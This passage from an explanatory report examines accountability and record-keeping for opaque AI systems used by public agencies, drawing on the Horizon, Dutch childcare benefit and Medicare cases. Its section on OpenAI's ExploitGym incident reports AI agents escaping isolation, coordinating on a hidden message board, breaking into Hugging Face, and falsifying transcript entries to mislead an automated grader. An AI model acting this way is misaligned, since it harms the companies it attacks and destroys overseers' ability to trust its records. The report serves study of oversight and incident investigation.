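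None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one the company evaluated for safety. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its customers can choose versions identified by date. The report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested, so an agency that recorded the date in its log still couldn't match a refusal to those results. One researcher did all the scoring for *Silent Updates*, and a co-author checked the evidence behind it.

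Suppliers also withdraw fixed versions, and the date can depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An investigator who found the model gone from one host might still find it on another for a while, but the second host may use different settings or filters, so its copy may behave differently.

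Researchers lose evidence for the same reasons. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) checked 40 studies and found that only seven gave a dated model version or a similarly precise identifier. Most of the others can't be repeated exactly, because nobody can be sure which model the researchers used.

### What suppliers disclose

The agency could protect itself by saving its own copies of documents, but only those the supplier discloses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on how much they publish about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting the 2025 edition in October 2026.

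The drop probably overstates how much companies changed. The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a new average of 41 and explains that the researchers made several criteria stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which came last with 14 points each. The new average is still slightly above the 2023 average of 37.

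Other figures still suggest a real decline. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Amazon, Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than most do.

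The index measures what companies publish, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent private records. A court can order the company to produce those records while the company exists. If the company goes bankrupt, an agency that uses its system may have little beyond the public documents it saved or the records it obtained under its contract.

### Prompts nobody can explain

The agency may keep every word of the system prompt and still lose the reason for some of them. Suppose that in 2028 an engineer adds a sentence telling the model not to treat a missing employer's address as suspicious, because the system has been refusing care workers employed in private homes. She leaves the following year without recording her reason. In 2031 a colleague deletes the sentence to tidy up the prompt, and the system starts refusing those workers again.

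An old rule in an ordinary program can be just as puzzling, but an engineer can usually work out which claims it affects. A sentence in a prompt may also influence claims that have nothing to do with addresses, which only testing can reveal. Testing every combination of ten unexplained sentences would require 1,024 prompts.

Engineers may then keep every old sentence because they are afraid to remove any. The same can happen with filters and other safeguards. Recording a reason and a date with each change would help, and so would adding a care worker's claim to the tests the agency runs before every update. That test would fail when someone deleted the sentence, even if nobody remembered why it was there.

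### Logs that expire or survive in pieces

Suppliers and agencies often delete logs on schedule, since European law lets them discard some after six months. Logs can also lose their meaning when an organisation changes its software. For example, if a log identifies each prompt by a number and an agency copies it to a new system without the list of prompts, the entries survive but nobody can tell what the prompts contained.

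The move can also make it harder to prove that nobody has altered the log. If the new software writes dates in a different format, the text of each entry no longer matches its code in the hash chain. The agency would therefore have to keep the original files and software that can still read them.

### Records tidied for an audit

Some records are unreliable because people deliberately changed or avoided them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work. In 87% of their organisations, the system was recorded automatically to some extent, and 16% of the organisations had found faults in their records. The faults included missing details, irrelevant information and inconsistencies between systems.

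When asked about staff behaviour, 23 respondents reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. An outside body could have detected the changes if it had held regular checkpoints of a hash-chained log.

Almost half the organisations (47%) also kept some records by hand. System design and updates were among the subjects respondents most often mentioned when describing these records. An investigator may need such design and update records to understand an opaque system, but they exist only if someone takes the time to write them.

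Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive, and some said their colleagues had become more careful.

The survey can't show how common these problems are in general. Chappidi and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and relied on their reports about their own workplaces. Most had no more than five years' experience, so few could have watched a system's records age over a decade. The 16% also includes only faults that someone noticed, so it misses any in organisations that never check their records. Each person answered only once, so the survey doesn't measure how quickly records deteriorate.

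### What a rerun needs

A preserved model could make up for some of these losses. Investigators could give an old model the same claim a hundred times, but they can't have a retired official decide it again as she would have in 2028. To retest one refusal by the benefits system in this way, they would need six things.

| What investigators need | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | They test a different model |
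| The system prompt | The model follows different instructions |
| The tools and the data those tools returned | A search of employment records returns today's entry instead of the one from 2028 |
| The claimant's documents | They have nothing to submit |
| The settings and surrounding software | Randomness, numerical precision or filters may change the result |
| A log entry that links the claim to the exact versions used | They don't know which weights, prompt and settings to use |

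Many services let customers reduce the randomness in a model's answers, which makes repeated answers more alike. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this helps only while the same version stays in service. Even identical weights can behave differently if a host stores them with less numerical precision to save memory. Of the seven hosting services Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

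Ordinary use makes reruns harder still. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's annual AI Index, notes that a model's output may depend on its context, the wording of a request and earlier exchanges. If the benefits system kept notes from one claim to the next, investigators would also need those notes for a rerun.

Better arrangements are technically possible. The hosting service Replicate identifies each model version by a hash and lets customers keep using old versions. A customer who records the hash can check later that the version is identical to the one it tested. This doesn't preserve the customer's prompt or documents, but it solves one of the hardest parts of the problem.

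### How small losses add up

Nobody has measured how long these six items usually survive. As an illustration, if each had a 90% chance of surviving any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all six survive t years would be 0.9⁶ᵗ. That is 53% after one year, 15% after three and 4% after five, even though each item on its own would have a 59% chance of lasting five years.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the only threat is a single event that would destroy all six items together, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, they either all survive or all disappear. Extra copies also make a large difference.

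| How the agency keeps the six items | All six survive 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each, lost independently | 53% | 15% | 4% |
| One copy of each, all lost together or not at all | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| Two independent copies of each, never checked | 94% | 63% | 33% |
| Two independent copies of each, with lost copies replaced every year | 94% | 83% | 74% |

Checking once a year more than doubles the five-year figure for two copies, because the agency can find the first loss while another copy still exists. It could do this by trying to rerun one old refusal each year. That would also reveal problems that counting files would miss, such as a prompt number that no longer refers to anything.

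Losing one item doesn't always make the rest useless. If the claimant's documents and the log entry survived but the model's weights were lost, a tribunal could still see that the system had never received her payslip. But investigators couldn't find out whether the model would have paid the claim if it had received the payslip.

### What developers promise to keep

The agency can keep its own prompts and documents, but only the company that controls the model can preserve its unpublished weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all models it has publicly released, and of future models it uses extensively internally, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote at the time that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

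When Anthropic retires a model, it will write a report on the model's use and interview the model about its development and deployment. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Such an interview is weak evidence about the model's past decisions, because a model's explanations can leave out what drove its answers.

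Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is a limited safeguard for accountability. The company doesn't promise to let a tribunal or a former customer use the weights, and it doesn't mention customers' prompts, tools, documents or logs. Anthropic says it retires models because of the cost of keeping them available, and it is considering keeping some available to the public after retirement.

There may also be good reasons to break such a promise. *On model weight preservation* gives the example of a model that turns out to be dangerous, such as by being able to help build biological weapons. Keeping its weights could be reckless, since someone might steal them or the model might copy itself elsewhere. This objection is weak for a model that only sorts benefit claims. It is more serious if the supplier built the system on a powerful general-purpose model, because that model's developer might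 have to destroy weights that a tribunal still needs.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so preserving it does not depend on one company's promise. If the supplier used one, the agency could demand a copy and store it with an independent archive. The copy would preserve the model's behaviour but not the record of how it was developed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data. An investigator who suspected that biased training examples had caused a refusal would still need the developer's records.

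If interpretability improves enough, future researchers might use preserved weights to explain a refusal that no one can explain today, and the written record would no longer be the only source. That is a strong reason to keep old weights, especially since storing them costs little. But the researchers would still need the claimant's documents and the prompt to know what the model was responding to. The methods may also take ten years to develop, which is too late for a claimant who has three years to appeal.

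## What could investigators reconstruct after things went wrong?

Three cases show how much evidence investigators can recover after weeks, years and decades. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and outside researchers were examining the records by the end of the month. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud for more than a decade before parliament established what had happened. British police are still investigating the scandal over Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office introduced more than 25 years ago.

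In each case, people lacked records they needed, but for different reasons. A lost record no longer exists, or nobody ever made it. A withheld record exists, but its holder keeps it from the people who need it. An ignored record reached somebody who could have acted on it and didn't. Better storage prevents losses, but it doesn't help a claimant whose opponent has the record and won't hand it over.

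| Case | System | Longest gap between the harm and the main investigation | Who held most of the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | AI agents taking a hacking test | Under three weeks | OpenAI |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A self-learning risk model, used alongside officials' own investigations | About 15 years | The tax administration |
| Horizon | Conventional accounting software | About 20 years | The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu |

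### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can use a particular weakness to break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open internet access. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

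On 5 July, responders investigating a server outage found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline and preserved its storage. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

The alert of 27 June is an example of an ignored record. Ignoring it was harder to excuse because the responders had already identified the test and the message board. A tired responder might reasonably dismiss an unexplained alert, since most come to nothing. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance at the time.

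The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, and its staff at first saw no connection with the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, during which it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. The two companies had kept their records independently, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

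### Six days with the transcripts

OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study how the agents had behaved. It planned one two-day visit but invited them back twice, for six days on site in total. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

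The researchers had a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. The first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI had picked out about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the researchers used the message board to check how much this search had missed. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but the transcripts covered the senders of only three of those 15. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

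For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers could now trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. Because many transcripts still had gaps, they estimate that the set covers a little over 90% of the board's activity.

Going from 30% to 90% changed what the investigators could conclude. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. With the fuller set, they could tell who had written and read each message, and could follow projects that involved hundreds of agents. If they had published after the second visit, they might have missed important events without knowing it, a risk they had warned OpenAI about.

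The transcripts also lacked timestamps for each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't restore them with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from points where the current time appeared in a transcript, for instance when an agent asked its computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from the times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The order of the main events is therefore fairly reliable, but it's often unclear which of two actions a few seconds apart came first.

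### False entries in the transcripts

Agents falsified parts of some transcripts to mislead an automated grader that they believed would check the transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. An earlier automated search for deception had missed them.

All the false entries the researchers found were small and obvious experiments. They found no case of an agent changing an earlier entry, but more skilful falsification would be harder to find, so they can't rule it out. Agents could also have altered the messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it, because OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, after agents had again gained administrator access to the server. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it.

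OpenAI writes that none of the agents' attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries Wijk and colleagues describe in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have been describing other attempts, or its graders may use different logs, but neither report explains the difference. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their agreed task. Their finding is better supported, because they give examples of commands whose recorded output was false.

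### Using AI to read the evidence

Nobody could read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged just one million each (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 65,000 hours to read them all, or about 40 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could by hand but found many passages hard to interpret without much more context.

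They know that these agents made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

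GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have detected any. The count of about 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement, because it decided which transcripts showed an attack. The accounts of the agents' motives also depend on its judgement, but the total number of messages doesn't depend on it much.

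Those accounts changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Early coverage described the aim as stealing test answers, but after reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the grader worked. Many were already confident that their task was impossible. Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents took, but only OpenAI's transcripts contained any stated reason for taking it. Even the transcripts may omit the agents' actual reasons, since a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect what caused its behavior.

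### What OpenAI kept control of

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' first message boards in May and their later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. As a result, no outsider has reported on why the staff on call let the test continue on 27 June.

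OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so some of the others appear only as paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

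Some questions stayed open even within the agreed period. The researchers don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the identified main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

### METR's list for a root-cause investigation

Shortly before this investigation began, METR published its own list of what such an investigation needs. METR wants to know both what an agent did and how it came to have the motives behind its misbehaviour. The table compares the list, as The Decoder describes it, with what Wijk and colleagues had.

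| What METR says investigators need | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the message board |
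| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The ability to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example for similar incidents | Outside the agreed task |
| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed task |

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is sensible, but it prevents the most direct experiment, which is to put the model in a similar situation again and change one condition at a time. A supervised session in an isolated laboratory might allow that experiment while keeping the model contained.

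OpenAI examined the causes itself and found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, which made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that during one training run they increasingly probed systems they weren't meant to touch. These findings are plausible explanations, and OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence against its own training, but outsiders can't check them without the training records.

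METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Its list is designed to explain an agent's behaviour, so investigators trying to explain the company's behaviour would also need the records of each alert, the messages between the people who handled it, and the reasons they gave for continuing.

### The Dutch risk score

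Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration later checks whether they were entitled to it. Between 2005 and 2019, the administration wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, by one estimate, and demanded that they repay the whole benefit. Many owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the administration also used a self-learning model that gave each application a risk score, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why an application had scored so high. They were the people best placed to notice a fault while the model was running, but they had only the application and its score to go on. They also couldn't record the reasons for a score in a parent's file.

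The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the administration €2.75 million. The authority could reach its conclusion from the model's inputs, without explaining any individual score. But a parent couldn't learn from the finding whether citizenship had changed the outcome in her own case.

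The model can't have caused the whole scandal, because the false accusations began eight years before it came into use. Many families came under suspicion when officials investigated their childcare agency. The administration also applied the rules so strictly that a small error or a missing payment could cost parents a full year's benefit. An inquiry into the algorithm alone would have missed this policy, which made the algorithm's mistakes so expensive for parents.

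Documents about the officials' own conduct were more revealing. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote a memo concluding that the administration had wronged one group of about 300 families and should compensate them. Her managers didn't follow the advice, and parliament received the memo only in 2020. Until then, parents who challenged the demands in court couldn't use it.

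When some parents asked for their own files in 2019, they received page after page of blacked-out text. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

### Horizon and the missing money

The sub-postmasters who ran local post offices did their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that wasn't AI. When it showed that money was missing, the Post Office held them responsible. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015.

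An engineer with access to the code might have traced a false shortfall to its cause, but for the sub-postmasters Horizon was as opaque as a learned model. They saw a figure on a screen that didn't match the cash in the till, and many reported this to the Post Office's helpline at the time. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

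Fujitsu's engineers recorded faults in Horizon as they found them. *Bates v Post Office Appendix 3* (2019), a glossary to the High Court's main judgment on Horizon, includes an entry for a "Known Error Log". The Post Office resisted disclosing this log when 555 sub-postmasters sued.

Once the High Court had the technical records, it could reach detailed conclusions about events many years earlier. Its *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists faults in the two versions of Horizon and the years in which they occurred. The glossary mentions MD5, a hashing method, but a hash can't show that a faulty program recorded the wrong figure.

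A public inquiry then examined what people had known. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days, and NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* reports that it examined nearly 2.3 million pages of documents. The chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He concluded that a number of senior people had known that the original version could make errors, and that some employees had also known of faults in its replacement. That volume deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves blame to a later volume.

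The police have so much material that reading it has become the main difficulty. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that they hold eight million documents and have 111 investigators. If each document took one investigator five minutes, the whole team would need nearly four years to read them all, doing nothing else. The police want 210 investigators. They aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, and warn that without that many investigators they could be up to five years late.

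### Lost, withheld and ignored records

Most of the harm in the Horizon case came from the Post Office's failure to disclose records that existed. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with Horizon and disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. Even a perfect archive would not have helped those defendants while the Post Office controlled what was released from it.

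Missing records are causing harm as the government tries to compensate the victims. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee fears incomplete records may hide people who are entitled to money. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that in October 2026 the British government announced an independent review for sub-postmasters who had been told there was too little evidence for a fixed payment. The government also announced an investigation into the software that some branches used before Horizon, for which the evidence is even older.

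The three categories can overlap. Palmen's managers ignored her memo, and parents then did not see it for three years. A record can also disappear because someone wants to withhold it permanently. In 2013 a barrister who advised the Post Office wrote that he had heard of an instruction to shred minutes of regular calls about Horizon's problems. A defendant cannot tell a shredded document from one that nobody wrote, but a court may treat the two very differently if it can find out which happened.

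Lost, withheld and ignored records need different remedies. Suppose a caseworker at the benefits agency reports that the system keeps refusing care workers whose employers have no office address. If the agency later deletes her report by mistake, a second copy would preserve it. If the agency has the report but won't give it to a claimant, the claimant needs a tribunal that can order its release. If a manager reads the report and does nothing, a copy or a tribunal order would come too late to help the people the system refuses in the meantime. The agency would need a rule that someone must answer such reports by a fixed date and record the reasons for any decision not to act.

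Investigators generally do better if they start early, because documents disappear and witnesses forget. But the people who examined Horizon after 20 years learned far more about what managers had known than the researchers who arrived at OpenAI after less than three weeks. The High Court and the inquiry could compel the Post Office to produce documents and witnesses, whereas the researchers had to ask OpenAI for each set of records and accept its limits on what they could investigate and publish.

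## Who answers for the system over its lifetime?

A tribunal that can order anyone to testify still has to decide whom to call. Suppose it finds that a benefits agency wrongly refused a care worker's claim. The supplier's engineers tested the model on scanned payslips, as the contract required, and the official who bought the system relied on their report. The manager allowed caseworkers six minutes per claim because there was no money for more staff. The caseworker followed the model's recommendation, which was usually right. They may all have acted reasonably on what they knew, even though the care worker lost her income.

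This is the problem of many hands, which the political philosopher Dennis Thompson named in 1980. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to respond: it can hold the whole organisation responsible, blame the person at the top, treat every member as equally responsible, or judge each person by their own contribution. The tribunal could easily make the agency pay, but the money would come from taxpayers. The agency's head could resign, though she may never have heard of the payslips. Blaming everyone would punish a caseworker who had objected along with the manager who ignored her. Judging each contribution is the fairest approach, but it works only if the tribunal can find out who decided what and what they knew at the time.

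Opacity makes this harder because nobody can settle the argument by finding a faulty line of code. The supplier can blame the agency's unusual claims, the agency can blame how the supplier trained the system, and it may be impossible to prove either wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the last person who handled a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if she had little control over it, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

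After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she had been watching television, but Uber had put her in a job that people do badly.

The benefits agency's caseworkers are in a similar position. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only as a formality and aren't built to respect that person's judgement.

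The agency's log makes this worse because it records the caseworker's name and the exact second she clicked "confirm", while the decision to give her six minutes may survive only in an old email. Unless the agency also records how much time and authority she had, and whether she asked for more, an investigator will find the strongest evidence against her, even though she had the least control.

### From purchase to retirement

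Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be assigned explicitly, with clear tasks for each person. The agency would need to do this at every stage of the system's life.

| Stage | Who decides | Record to make | Who keeps it | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Head of benefits | Why the agency bought the system, which tests it relied on and what error rate it accepted | Agency | Whether the agency accepted a risk or overlooked it |
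| Launch | A named senior owner | Version, prompt, queue rules, time per claim and caseworkers' results on planted errors | Agency | Who set the limits the caseworkers worked under |
| Model update | Supplier proposes, owner accepts | What changed, why, and the results of repeated tests | Both | Which refusals the change affected |
| Incident | Supervisor suspends, owner decides when to restart | When each person learned of the problem and what they did | Agency, with a copy for the regulator | Who caused the delay, and which claimants to repay |
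| Change of supplier | Head of benefits | A list of all logs, prompts, versions and open disputes | Agency | Any explanation of the old supplier's refusals |
| Retirement | Head of benefits | Known faults, where the records are, and who will answer questions | Agency's archive | Anyone able to answer a late appeal |

Some agencies fail to make even the simplest of these records. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes a national audit of Services Australia, which runs the country's health insurance and welfare payments. The agency had stopped matching people's data under a 1990 law and followed voluntary guidelines instead. The auditors found "no documented rationale or legal advice" for the change. The agency may have had a good reason, but parliament can't assess it without a record.

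The benefits agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should settle three matters then. The first is access to logs. The supplier should deliver the log of any claim within, say, five working days, in a format that the agency can read without the supplier's software. Once the agency reports a dispute about a claim, the supplier should not delete that claim's log. The contract should also let the agency pass logs to tribunals and auditors, since otherwise the supplier could object that they contain trade secrets.

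The contract should also require notice of changes to the model, the prompt or the filters, including changes the supplier considers minor. If the agency had 20 working days' notice and the right to stay on the old version until it finished testing the new one, it could reject a bad update. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so the supplier could make those immediately and report them the same day. The supplier will probably charge for keeping two versions available.

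Sometimes the agency makes the change itself. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties. If an agency official rewrote the prompt, the agency and the supplier might later dispute which of them was responsible, so the record of each change should show who made it.

Good records also make an incident quicker to repair. Suppose an update makes the system misread photographed payslips, and the agency notices after 25 working days. By then the system has recommended 8,750 refusals. Rechecking them all at six minutes each would take 875 hours, or 25 working days for all five caseworkers. If the caseworkers can tell from the log that only 500 of those claims included a photograph, they can recheck just those in 50 hours.

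The handover terms matter most when the agency changes supplier. The old supplier has little reason to help a customer it has lost, and the new one can't explain refusals it didn't make. The agency could hold back the last payment until the old supplier has delivered the records and staff have used them to reconstruct a few old refusals. Withholding payment won't work against a bankrupt supplier, which is a reason to collect copies throughout the contract.

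Retiring the system doesn't end the agency's responsibility either. Claimants can still challenge recent refusals after the agency switches it off, so someone has to be able to answer for those refusals until the last deadline for a challenge passes.

### The Medicare portal

A case in Australia shows how an account of an incident can be delayed at several points. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

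Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November. The dates below are Australian; it was 18 June in the United States when the break-in happened.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the breach |
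| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but didn't tell Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office didn't know |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body set up that year, heard about the breach only on 19 September. A minister's representative had suggested consulting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised".

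OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. An early, incomplete warning would have been enough, because Services Australia confirmed the weakness within five days of receiving the email. Waiting can be sensible, since an inaccurate warning might lead an agency to shut down a service unnecessarily, but Kwon conceded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours.

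Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. OpenAI found the breach by searching records of billions of agent runs. Services Australia then checked its own logs for anything the agent had done beyond what OpenAI described, but it had no reason to look until OpenAI told it about the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that reporting such breaches was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

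On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and promised a new AI safety regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the text as asking the government only to "consider" it. The post also reports that the government didn't publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations follow from them.

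The consequences for OpenAI have been limited so far, though it had to apologise publicly and explain itself to parliament. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. The police told parliament that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

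### A named owner and internal auditors

One remedy for the problem of many hands is to name in advance a senior person who must answer for the system. British financial regulators already require this of banks. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the bank properly supervised its supplier. The benefits agency could give its system's owner a similar duty, but it would also have to give her the power to refuse an update or hire more caseworkers, so that she wouldn't be blamed for failures she couldn't prevent.

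Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, proposes that a senior leader should be able to defend an important decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents. He argues that an audit trail can record every step without showing that anyone understood the decision or took responsibility for it.

Shabad's main example is Danske Bank, which faced investigations over money laundering. Denmark's financial regulator found that the bank had documented its decisions too poorly for its boards to answer questions about them. The finding supports his view that someone has to understand a decision, but it also supports keeping better documents. His ban on notes seems too strict, since memories fade and the person who made the decision may have left. The agency should require an outgoing owner to go through past decisions and open disputes with her successor, and both should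 sign a record of the handover.

Internal auditors can check whether the owner is doing her job, but they can't make the organisation act on what they find. In early 2014 Danske Bank's internal auditors confirmed a whistleblower's concerns about its Estonian branch, but the bank was still closing the accounts in question in 2015. The benefits agency's auditors should therefore be able to report directly to the national audit office if managers ignore them.

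### Keeping a safety case current

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states its assumptions so that people can see when one stops being true.

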